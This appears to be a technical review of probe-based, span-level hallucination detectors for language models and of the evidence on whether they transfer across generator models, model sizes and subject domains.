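# Transfer of span-level hallucination detectors across models, sizes and domains

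## What does a span-level hallucination detector do, and what can be transferred?

A hallucination here means content written by a large language model that is false about the world or unsupported by a document supplied to the model. In a long answer, hallucinations usually appear among true statements. For example, a biography may give the right birthplace but the wrong birth year. A hallucination detector scores text for such errors. Many detectors return one verdict for a whole answer, while a span-level detector marks the words that are wrong or unsupported. A span is a run of consecutive words, such as a name, a date or a clause, with a single label of hallucinated or not hallucinated.

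Building a detector takes a lot of labelled text, since a person or another model has to check every name and date in thousands of answers, and new language models appear every few months. A detector built around one model would save most of that work if it also worked on text from other models, larger or smaller, and on subjects absent from its training data. The published results look contradictory at first, partly because several studies use "cross-model" for quite different experiments. Understanding the parts of a detector makes it easier to see how those experiments differ.

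### Tokens, probes and spans

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871." The city is right and the year is wrong (it was 1867). A model might split the year into two tokens, "18" and "71". At each of its layers the model holds a vector of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state, which depends on that token and on all the text before it. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. The usual form is linear:

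$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$.

Suppose the probe gives "Warsaw" 0.05, "18" 0.14 and "71" 0.86. The year is one span with two token scores, which have to be combined into one. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum, so the year scores 0.86. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) takes the average, which would give 0.50 and leave the case undecided. The maximum seems better here, because "18" is also in the true year and only "71" is wrong.

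There is some evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied RAGTruth, a corpus of model answers with hallucinated passages marked. The first token of a hallucinated span was much easier to tell from correct text (an AUC near 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect) than later tokens, which scored only just above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so averaging would dilute the first token's signal. The study used the model's output probabilities, not its hidden states, so the result supports taking the maximum of probe scores only by analogy. Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because a longer stretch of text is more likely to contain a stray high score.

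CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that anyone with the prompt, the response and the model can rebuild the model's hidden states by feeding the finished text back through it, a procedure called forced decoding. The same procedure can be used with a model that didn't write the text. A language model that reads someone else's text so that a probe can use its hidden states is called an observer, a term from *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025). In that paper, a separate frozen model reads a source passage and a candidate continuation, and a linear probe scores the final full stop.

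### False about the world, or unsupported by a document

The definition of hallucination above combines two standards, factual accuracy and faithfulness to the supplied text, and an answer can meet one but fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text. CH-Wang's group train their probes on faithfulness, using summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions written from supplied facts. In their data, a summary that adds a true remark about Nubian goats counts as hallucinated if the article never mentions it. Obeso's group train on factual accuracy and check each entity against the web.

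In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly still, as output inconsistent with the input or with the model's own training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. This distinction is sensible for someone repairing a model, since the two faults need different repairs. But a reader mostly wants to know that the answer is wrong, and an annotator with web search would mark it wrong.

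The standard used to judge a span affects transfer because it determines how much knowledge the detector needs beyond its input. If a source document is supplied, any capable model can check the text against it. Without one, a probe can only use what its underlying model learned in training, so it has little basis for judging a claim about Curie's birth year if that model never learned the year.

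### Where the labels come from

Obeso and colleagues start with prompts that provoke detailed answers. They found that the 2,280 fact-seeking prompts in the existing LongFact set often drew vague replies, so they wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. Its largest part has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow seed topics in law, medicine, science, engineering, history, geography and the arts. They added 500 questions about notable people, about 1,000 prompts that ask for references throughout the text, and 500 questions about landmark United States court cases. They chose landmark cases because the models refused to answer about less famous ones, and a refusal contains almost nothing to label. Each prompt ends with a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.

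The model under study then answers the prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, copies out every entity it finds in each answer (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities, citations). It searches for evidence and labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To be labelled "Supported", an entity must be correct in its sentence, not merely exist. "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" both count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail that the search cannot confirm is labelled a hallucination in the training data. The pipeline discards any span that it cannot match to the original answer, which removes entities that Claude made up.

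Most spans are short, with a median length of five tokens. The longer ones are mainly relation errors, where every name is real but the claim that links them may be false. For example, the annotator labels the whole phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" because no single word is the mistake.

A human annotator who could not see the machine's labels agreed with 84% of them on a random sample of 50 spans. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The group also planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the pipeline caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%. It correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, and missed the rest because it never extracted them. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text. If those rates held for an answer with 100 entities, 15 of them false, the pipeline would flag about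 12 of the false ones and about 13 true ones. The group suspect that real hallucinations are harder to verify than Wikipedia material, so these figures may overstate the pipeline's accuracy.

Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the measured AUC of two detectors by only about 0.01. This suggests that measured performance is not very sensitive to the choice of annotator, although two models from one developer may well make the same mistakes. People also find the task hard. In *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked unsupported text in 100 long answers and reached only moderate character-level agreement (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

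Annotating an answer costs about $0.70 and takes about 45 seconds. Annotating the roughly 22,000 long answers in the full training set, which come from five models, therefore costs about $15,000.

### The probe and its loss

The probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way up the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The linear version leaves the language model unchanged. The LoRA version also trains low-rank adapters, which are small weight matrices added to all the layers below the probe, to make the hidden states more useful for the task.

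Both versions train on the same loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals $-\log p$ when the true label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The first sum runs over $T$, all the tokens in the answer. A token inside a labelled span takes the span's label, $y_i = y_s$, and every other token counts as correct, $y_i = 0$. The factor $c_i$ is 10 (the group's $\alpha$) for tokens inside a span and 1 elsewhere. Without it, the many tokens outside spans would dominate the sum. The lower weight on those tokens also limits the damage from errors the annotator missed, which the loss treats as correct.

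The second sum runs over the labelled spans $S$ and uses only the highest score in each. In the Curie sentence, the two token scores were 0.14 and 0.86, and the right label is 1. The token-wise loss is 1.97 for "18" and 0.15 for "71", each multiplied by 10, so it pushes the probe to raise its score on "18" even though those digits are correct. The span loss is 0.15, which is already close to its minimum. In a supported span, the highest score has to be low, so every token's score has to be low. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each span.

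When the model that writes the text also carries the LoRA probe's adapters, the adapters change what it writes. With no restraint, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. The group therefore adds a penalty that keeps the adapted model close to the original. One such penalty, on changes in the model's output probabilities, brought MMLU back to 71.2% and lowered detection AUC by less than 0.01. The problem mostly goes away for an observer, which only reads the text.

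### Reading the scores

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. For example, if two false entities score 0.9 and 0.4 and three true ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the false entity scores higher in five of the six false-true pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. On answers to LongFact prompts, the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues reach an AUC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. Their LoRA probes reach 0.89 and 0.90 for the same two models.

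AUC measures how well a detector ranks entities, but using the detector requires a threshold. Recall at a 10% false positive rate (R@0.1) is the share of false entities the detector catches when the threshold is set so that one true entity in ten triggers an alarm. The LoRA probes catch about 70%. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, also depends on the base rate, the share of entities that are hallucinated. With 150 false entities in 1,000, such a detector raises 105 correct alarms and 85 false ones, a precision of 55%. With 50 in 1,000, it raises 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and precision drops to 27%, even though AUC and R@0.1 are unchanged.

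PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, makes this visible. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that a random guesser's PR-AUC equals the base rate, while its AUC is always 0.5. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled, 15% of entities are false. Their best method scores an AUC of 0.78 and a PR-AUC of 0.40 there. Another scores 0.57 and 0.17, hardly better than guessing on either measure.

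PR-AUC has drawbacks too, though. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it has no general advantage over AUROC when positives are rare, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positives are common. When pooled over several generators (the models that wrote the text), it could therefore favour detectors that improve on the most error-prone one. PR-AUC scores are also hard to compare across datasets. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), hallucinated tokens make up 5.6% of the training data in RAGTruth and 53% in PsiloQA, another corpus with marked spans. At those rates, random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.06 on RAGTruth and 0.53 on PsiloQA.

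A score also depends on what counts as one item. There are three common choices:

- Span-level scoring gives each marked span its own label and score.
- Answer-level scoring asks whether the answer to a question is right. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, work this way, with one label per answer and a probe on a single hidden state.
- Response-level scoring asks whether a whole text contains any hallucination at all.

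The same detector can score quite differently on whole responses and on spans. CH-Wang and colleagues' best probe on restaurant descriptions gets an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.90 for responses and 0.56 for spans. More than half of the responses contain an error, so a tuned coin toss already scores 0.71 on responses, but only 0.13 on spans. The probe's lower span score therefore does not mean that it is bad at spans.

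"Span-level" detection covers more than one task. In the long-form tests of Obeso's group, the annotator has already marked the spans and the detector only ranks them, so a high score on an ordinary word outside any span does not hurt its result. In Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual competition, the detector must also find the boundaries. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes the competition's metric as the number of characters that the prediction and the reference share, divided by the number that either one covers. A detector that marks "in 1871" where the reference has "1871" gets 4/7, or 0.57. An AUC of 0.90 on ready-made spans therefore does not guarantee good highlighting on raw text. For mathematics, Obeso's group labels the final answer right or wrong and scores the entire response by its highest token score, so that test is not span-level.

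### What can move

A detector built this way has separable parts: a language model, a fitted probe, the labelled text used to train the probe, and the subject of that text. "Transfer" can mean moving any of them.

| | What moves | Model to run in training | Model to run when checking a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer detection | The complete detector, to text by another generator | The detector's own model | The detector's own model, as a reader |
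| Label reuse | Annotated text, to train a probe on another model | The model that the new probe reads | The same model |
| Probe weight transfer | The fitted weights, to another model's hidden states | The source model | The target model, with access to its hidden states |
| Domain transfer | The subject or task | The detector's own model | The same model |

Observer detection often works. It needs only the generated text and preferably the prompt, so people can use it with a commercial model whose interface hides the internals. However, it requires a second model to read everything, whereas a probe inside the generator scores tokens as they appear with almost no extra computation.

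Reusing labels saves the cost of annotating new answers. To build a probe for Mistral-Small-24B, for example, a researcher can run that model over existing labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and train the probe on Mistral's hidden states. The main Llama results of Obeso and colleagues already involve some label reuse, because they trained those probes on labelled text from all five models in the study. When they tested one model's detector on another model's text, however, they trained each detector only on answers from its own model.

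Transferring a probe's weights to another model usually fails. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192, so weights from one do not fit the other. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason for the hundredth number to mean the same thing in two separately trained models. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore map the hidden states of different models into a shared space before they test a detector on an unseen model. They call this problem "cross-model hallucination detection", and it requires the unseen model's own hidden states. Obeso's group use the term "cross-model generalization", and Mrykhin and Malykh use "cross-model transfer", for experiments that do not use the generator's hidden states, so their good results are consistent with the poor results on raw hidden states in *CHORD*.

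In domain transfer, the text changes, for example from biographies to medical advice, while the models may all stay the same. Answer length and the base rate usually change with the subject. Studies also combine types of transfer. If a probe trained on Llama's biographies is tested on medical answers written by a different model, the test involves both observer detection and domain transfer, and we can't tell from a poor score which of the two caused it.

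## Can one model's hidden states flag errors in another model's text?

One model's hidden states can usually flag errors in another model's long factual answers. In the main test, by Obeso and colleagues, detectors' AUC was only a few hundredths lower on another model's answers than on their own model's. It is less clear what the detectors had learned, because all five models answered the same questions and a single annotator labelled all the answers.

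### How an observer processes an answer

Suppose a commercial model has written "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871" and the detector is a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's tokenizer splits the question and the finished answer into tokens, and Llama processes them without generating anything. The probe gives each token a probability, and the highest probability in a span becomes the span's score.

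These tokens may differ from the ones the generator used. One tokenizer might split the year into two tokens and another into four single digits. The labels still apply, because each labelled entity is a string of text that a program can find under any tokenizer.

Llama computes the same hidden states for a given text whether Llama or another model wrote it, but the kind of text differs. Obeso's group sampled answers at temperature 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next token, so few tokens in an answer are improbable to the model that wrote it. More may be improbable to an observer model. For example, if Llama has learned that Curie was born in 1867, it would assign "1871" a low probability, which could help the probe. But the observer has no access to the generator's hidden states, which may have reflected any uncertainty about the date. It isn't obvious in advance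 which effect is larger.

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states takes about 4,096 multiplications per token, but using Llama-3.1-8B to observe another model's text requires running the whole model, which takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or two per parameter. This adds about a ninth to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter generator and doubles that of an 8-billion-parameter one. The added delay is proportionally smaller because the observer can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, while the generator has to produce them one by one. The observer also needs about 16 gigabytes of additional memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

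### Five detectors and five generators

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They trained each probe only on its own model's annotated answers, then used it to score the answers of all five models. This gives a five-by-five grid of AUCs, with the same-model results on the diagonal. All five models answered the same 2,000 test prompts, half from LongFact and half from LongFact++, none of which were in the training data.

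Detectors reading another model's text typically have AUCs within 0.02 to 0.04 of those reading their own model's text. A drop from 0.89 to 0.86 means that the detector puts 14 of every 100 false-true pairs in the wrong order instead of 11. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B's LoRA probe with a linear one lowers the AUC by about 0.04, near the top of that range. Even with this loss, the detectors do much better than simpler methods. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the generator's words were under its own predictions, has an AUC of only 0.76 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the LongFact prompts.

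"Within 0.02 to 0.04 of the diagonal" is a little ambiguous because there are two diagonal scores to compare against. If we compare Qwen's detector on Gemma's answers with the same detector on Qwen's answers, the gap may reflect how hard each model's answers are to check. If we instead compare it with Gemma's detector on Gemma's answers, the gap may reflect how good a detector each model makes. Both differences appear in the grid, where larger models make better detectors and write answers that are harder to check. Training data may also matter, since each Llama model contributes 8,000 long answers in the group's standard setup and each of the other three contributes only 2,000. The small gaps are encouraging for anyone who wants to use an observer, but they don't isolate the effect of having written the text.

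### Training on borrowed labels

The same group tested label reuse with Mistral-Small-24B. They trained one probe on Mistral's own answers and another on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, then tested both on text from each model. The AUCs differed by no more than 0.02. Both probes used Mistral's hidden states, so they differed only in which model wrote the training text. Reusing 2,000 annotations saves about $1,400, and the group released their annotations for others to reuse. The test covered only one detector model and one source of borrowed text, so it would be useful to repeat it with a less capable detector or text from a less similar model.

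The headline results for the two Llama models rely far more on other models' text. Their probes trained on a pool of about 25,000 labelled answers by all five models, 22,000 of them long and 3,000 short answers to trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 40% of the pool and Llama-3.3-70B wrote 36%, so most of each probe's training text came from other models. The AUCs of 0.89 and 0.90 on LongFact are therefore same-model results only in that each probe was tested on its own model's answers. The cross-model gap should be measured against the diagonal of the grid, where each probe trained only on its own model's answers. The extra text may not have helped much. Qwen's probe trained on just 2,000 of Qwen's own answers and also reached 0.89 on LongFact, although it was scored on different answers, so the comparison is rough.

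Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the released annotations to train two new probes on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, one linear and the other a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can pick up non-linear patterns. They tested both on LongFact text written by Qwen and on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical questions from HealthBench and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table gives recall at a 10% false positive rate, counted over tokens.

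| Test text | Author of the text | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| LongFact-Augmented | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.69 |

On HealthBench, both probes did slightly better on Llama's text than on Qwen's own. On TriviaQA, the linear probe nearly failed, but the MLP did not. Neither result isolates the effect of switching to another model's text, because the subject or length of the answers also changed. Obeso's grid used only LoRA probes, whose adapters change the model that reads the text. In these tests the language model was frozen, so the HealthBench result suggests that ordinary hidden states already contain a usable signal about another model's errors.

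I would not rely on the AUCs that Liang and Wang report, however.

Liang and Wang's AUC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places for every probe, so at least one column is wrong. The HealthBench numbers look like accuracies because, when combined with each probe's precision and recall, they imply the same share of hallucinated tokens for both probes, 2.9%. At that base rate, a detector that never flagged a token would be 97.1% accurate, which is higher than the 96.5% and 95.5% listed for the two probes. The linear probe's precision on HealthBench is 40% and its recall is 38%, a weaker result than an AUC of 0.96 suggests.

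### Have the probes found something "model-agnostic"?

Obeso and colleagues infer from the small gaps in the grid that their probes "mostly capture model-agnostic features of factuality". The grid does show that a detector can flag errors in text from a different model, but the claim about features goes further. The five detectors have separate weights and use different hidden states, and the experiment doesn't compare the features they rely on. They could all succeed on other models' text for reasons that have little to do with truth.

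One such reason is obscurity. Language models learn from overlapping data, so a detail that is rare in one model's training data is probably rare in another's. A detector that only detected obscurity would catch many errors by any of the five generators, but it would also flag obscure details that are true.

The annotator could have a similar effect, because it applied the same rules to all five models' answers and counted unverifiable details as hallucinated. A detector can therefore raise its score by predicting which details a web search will fail to confirm, and that ability would transfer fully to the other four models' test sets. Relabelling with Claude Opus 4 hardly changed the scores, but it used the same instructions and treated unverifiable details the same way.

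The training and test prompts may also overlap in topic. LongFact++ has 20 questions on each of its narrow topics, and the group describe removing the test prompts from the training pool, not whole topics. A detector may therefore have trained on answers to questions closely related to the test questions. The training prompts for all five models came from that pool, so any benefit would appear across the whole grid.

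Some evidence suggests that detectors do more than rank entities by type. Ranking by type could work fairly well overall if citations were mostly false and place names mostly true, but it would be close to guessing within a type. Obeso and colleagues found broadly similar AUCs across the categories they examined in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, such as dates, people and organisations. These categories are broad, so the check can't rule out finer cues. For example, an exact day in an obscure biography is more likely to be wrong than the year of a famous battle, though both count as dates.

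A control that works from the text but lacks factual knowledge would help show whether the transfer comes from wording and topic or from what the observers know. It could be a word-count classifier or a very small language model, trained on the same labels and tested on the same five sets of answers. If it reached an AUC of 0.85, wording and topic would explain most of the transfer. If it stayed near 0.65, the observers' knowledge would have to explain much of the rest.

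The paper has no such control. The nearest experiment fine-tuned the models, again with LoRA adapters, to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence contained a hallucination. Without fine-tuning, the models had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on this kind of question for long answers, and fine-tuning barely helped. The fine-tuned models should have learned to use easy surface cues if there were any, so the result is weak evidence against the surface explanation. The result is odd, though, because the LoRA probes learned the task well from similar labels, and the researchers concede that a better setup might have worked.

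In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025) found that much of the leading detectors' performance on RAGTruth came from a spurious correlation in the data. After controlling for this, they found that the detectors did no better than supervised linear probes.

### Other labels and newer models

If shared prompts and a shared annotator explained the good transfer, it should weaken when those change. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) tests this, although it scores claims rather than spans. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o-mini, breaks each answer into standalone sentences, such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences". A Llama model processes each sentence separately, and the probe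 usually works best on the final token. The labels come from automatic checks against Wikipedia or web search results. The probes are trained on LongFact topics and tested on biographies.

The probes' AUCs range from 0.73 to 0.76 on the Llama models' own claims and from 0.62 to 0.71 on claims from GPT-4o-mini's answers. The drop is 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the size of the Llama model, which is clearly larger than the drop Obeso's group found. Unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause, because the auxiliary model rewrites every claim before the probe's model processes it. GPT-4o-mini's errors may be harder to recognise. Han and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models encode "fairly universal representations of factuality", an inference open to the same objections as the one from the five-by-five grid.

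*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Detectors using another model's hidden states could match or exceed those using the generating model's own, in some cases even when the other model was smaller. The experiments used PsiloQA and RAGTruth, so neither the prompts nor the labels came from Obeso's pipeline. The task was also harder than ranking spans that an annotator had already marked, because the detector had to label every token as correct, as the first token of a hallucinated span, or as a continuation of one. In the test text by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, only 2.4% of tokens begin a hallucinated span. A detector using SmolLM2's own hidden states found these tokens with a PR-AUC of 0.36, against 0.024 for guessing.

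This is the closest thing to an independent confirmation at span level, but the generators were small and fairly old: SmolLM2, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Such models contain little factual knowledge, so another model may easily contain more. The test sets are small too, with 265 hallucinated spans for SmolLM2 and only 57 for Mistral.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a different annotator and a newer model. They had Gemma-3-12B answer the LongFact++ prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro label the claims using web search. They then trained Gemma to retract or correct its own errors, using probes on a frozen copy of the original model to grade each attempt. The frozen copy is an observer because it processes text written by a model whose weights have changed. The complete system, which also uses probes to find the errors, made hallucinations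 58% less likely. But the observer and generator began as the same model, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between model families.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) and *Grounding Probes* (2026) also apply observers to answers based on supplied documents, from both open and closed models. *Grounding Probes* does not include a probe on a generator's own hidden states, so it cannot measure how much detection performance is lost by using an observer instead.

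Nobody seems to have repeated the five-by-five test with models released in 2026. The original five all date from 2024 or January 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Larger models' answers were harder to check in that test, probably because they contained true details that the smaller detectors had never learned. This problem could be much worse when an old 8-billion-parameter observer checks text from a current generator, and many of the details it flags could be correct.

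## What matters more: that the detector wrote the text, or that it is larger?

For factual errors, a detector's factual knowledge usually matters more than whether its model wrote the text. Larger models tend to have more of this knowledge, and they make better detectors in nearly every test that varies size. Models do seem to have some information about their own factual mistakes that isn't available to other models, but it usually adds only a few hundredths of AUC, and a detector with more factual knowledge can make up the difference. Most of the controlled evidence comes from scoring whole answers, and the one direct test on spans is very small.

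### Three signals a detector could use

Three signals could help a detector catch the wrong year in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871". The generator's hidden states may reflect uncertainty about the year. The detector's model may have stored the correct year, 1867. Or the probe may have learned that claims worded like this are often wrong, without using any facts about Curie. The effect of changing the detector should depend on which signal it uses.

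| Signal | Generator checks its own text | Larger observer | Smaller observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's uncertainty | Best | Worse, with only indirect access | Worse, with only indirect access |
| Knowledge of the world | Poor on errors due to ignorance | Best | Worst, especially on a larger generator's text |
| Wording | Good | About the same | About the same |

An observer's own uncertainty about a topic is a rough guide to the generator's, because similar questions are hard for models trained on similar data.

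A detector larger than the generator may have learned facts that the generator did not. A smaller detector may be as uncertain about many true details in the generator's answer as it is about the false ones.

Measures of a generator's uncertainty that don't use a probe are weak detectors of hallucination in long answers. Obeso and colleagues tested perplexity, the entropy of the next-token distribution, and semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. On Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers, all three had an AUC of about 0.71, while a linear probe reached 0.87. The measures did better on trivia questions, but the improvement was smaller for the larger model. Entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.84 on Llama-3.3-70B's. Hidden states may contain more information about uncertainty than the output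 probabilities do, so these figures are not an upper limit on how well a generator's uncertainty can predict hallucination.

### Size in long answers

In the five-by-five grid from the same paper, larger detectors do better on every generator's text, and every detector does worse on text from larger generators. The knowledge signal predicts both effects.

When a model checks its own text, the two effects work against each other, so same-model scores understate the benefit of size. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B's LoRA probe has an AUC of 0.895 on that model's LongFact answers. The probe for Mistral-Small-24B, which is more than three times as large, has an AUC of 0.889 on Mistral's answers.

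Two other differences could explain part of the larger detectors' advantage. The group point out that the same LoRA settings give a larger model more adapter parameters. Llama-3.3-70B gets roughly five times as many as Llama-3.1-8B because it has 80 layers rather than 32, and each layer is twice as wide. Each Llama model also had four times as many of its own long answers in training as each of the other models.

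The linear probes help with both problems, because they have no adapters and the two Llama probes trained on the same pool of answers. On LongFact++, the linear probe has an AUC of 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Llama-3.3-70B, even though the larger model's text should be harder to check. On LongFact the gap is only 0.01. The larger model's probe has twice as many weights, but the adapters differ in size by much more. Size therefore seems to help even without adapters, though probably less than the grid suggests.

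Han and colleagues also found that larger detectors did better when they used simple probes on frozen models to check claims. From the 3-billion-parameter Llama to the 405-billion one, AUC rose by 0.03 on each model's own claims and by 0.08 on claims by GPT-4o-mini, which is from another developer. The models read rewritten claims, so even a model checking its own claims did not have the hidden states from when it wrote the answer. This removes most of the uncertainty signal and leaves mainly knowledge and wording.

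Their results are less consistent on whether larger generators' hallucinations are harder to detect. The 3B model's AUC fell steadily as the generator got larger, from 0.73 on its own claims to 0.70 on the 405B model's. But the 8B model did better on the 405B model's claims (0.77) than on its own (0.74). The 70B model also scored 0.77 on the 405B model's claims, slightly above the 405B model's own score. The test set could include as few as 30 biographies, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

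### Size in short answers

Mrykhin and Malykh ran a similar comparison on trivia questions, with one label for each answer. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors, called prompt embeddings, into the input of a frozen language model. These work like an instruction added to the question, except that they are learned and need not correspond to words. A linear probe, trained together with the vectors, labels the answer using one hidden state near its end. With five vectors on Qwen3-8B, the method trains about 25,000 parameters, compared with millions in a typical set of LoRA adapters.

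When the detector for each Qwen3 model is tested on that model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, its AUC is 0.79 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.86 for 8 billion and 0.87 for 32 billion. Plain linear probes on the same models have an AUC of about 0.76 at all three sizes. This could again be because larger models make better detectors but also write text that is harder to check, with the learned vectors drawing out knowledge that a plain probe misses.

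For the cross-model test, the researchers trained each detector on its own model's answers and ran it on answers from the other models. One comparison used the three Qwen3 sizes, and another used the two larger Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was typically the largest, Qwen3-32B. Smaller detectors did worse on answers from stronger models, though they remained reasonably competitive. Gemma used settings chosen for other models, which may have slightly hurt its performance.

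The two findings are compatible. A given detector works best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a particular model's answers is the largest one. People usually have to check a particular model's answers, so size is usually the better basis for choosing a detector.

The first finding also differs from the pattern in Obeso's grid, where every detector did better on smaller models' text. Qwen3-32B generally did best on its own answers, which should be the hardest of the three Qwen sets. This may be because trivia questions themselves contain much of the evidence. A detector trained on Qwen3-32B's mistakes might learn to predict errors only on very obscure questions, and so miss the many errors that a 0.6B model makes on easier ones.

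If so, the advantage comes from the training text and has little to do with private information in the hidden states. Each detector had trained only on its own model's answers, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A fairer test would train every detector on answers from the generator it will check, and vary only the model that supplies the hidden states.

### Do models have privileged knowledge of their own mistakes?

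*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) helped establish the idea that language models can assess themselves. The researchers asked models for the probability that their own proposed answers were true, and also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. Both methods gave encouraging results. But a model's success at predicting its own errors is evidence of self-knowledge only if another model can't predict them equally well.

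Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made that comparison for whole answers to MMLU questions. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether an answer was right, separately for each model's answers. On Llama's answers, Qwen had an AUC of 0.88 and Llama 0.79. On Qwen's answers, the AUCs were 0.84 for Qwen and 0.78 for Llama. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so a difference in adapter size can't explain much of Qwen's advantage. Qwen is better at MMLU itself, getting 83.5% of the questions right against 78.3% for Llama.

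Most of Qwen's lead over Llama disappeared when the researchers supplied only the questions, so that Qwen could no longer check the answers against its own knowledge. Both models predicted Llama's success with an AUC of 0.75. For predicting Qwen's success, Qwen's AUC was 0.76 and Llama's was 0.73. That small difference could be self-knowledge, but Llama had no matching advantage in predicting its own success.

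They also varied size within the Gemma 3 family. On the 4B model's answers, the 4B detector was right 69% of the time, the 12B detector 82% and the 27B detector 83%. On the 27B model's answers, the three detectors were right 79%, 81% and 83% of the time. The 4B detector is hardly useful there, because the 27B model answers 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly, so a detector that marked every answer correct would be right about as often.

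However, a detector doesn't have to be larger to do better. In another test, without fine-tuning, the researchers compared five models as judges of each other's answers, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for Llama3.1-8B itself, which is about the same size. This again suggests that knowledge, or skill in applying it, matters, and that parameter count is only a rough guide when choosing an observer.

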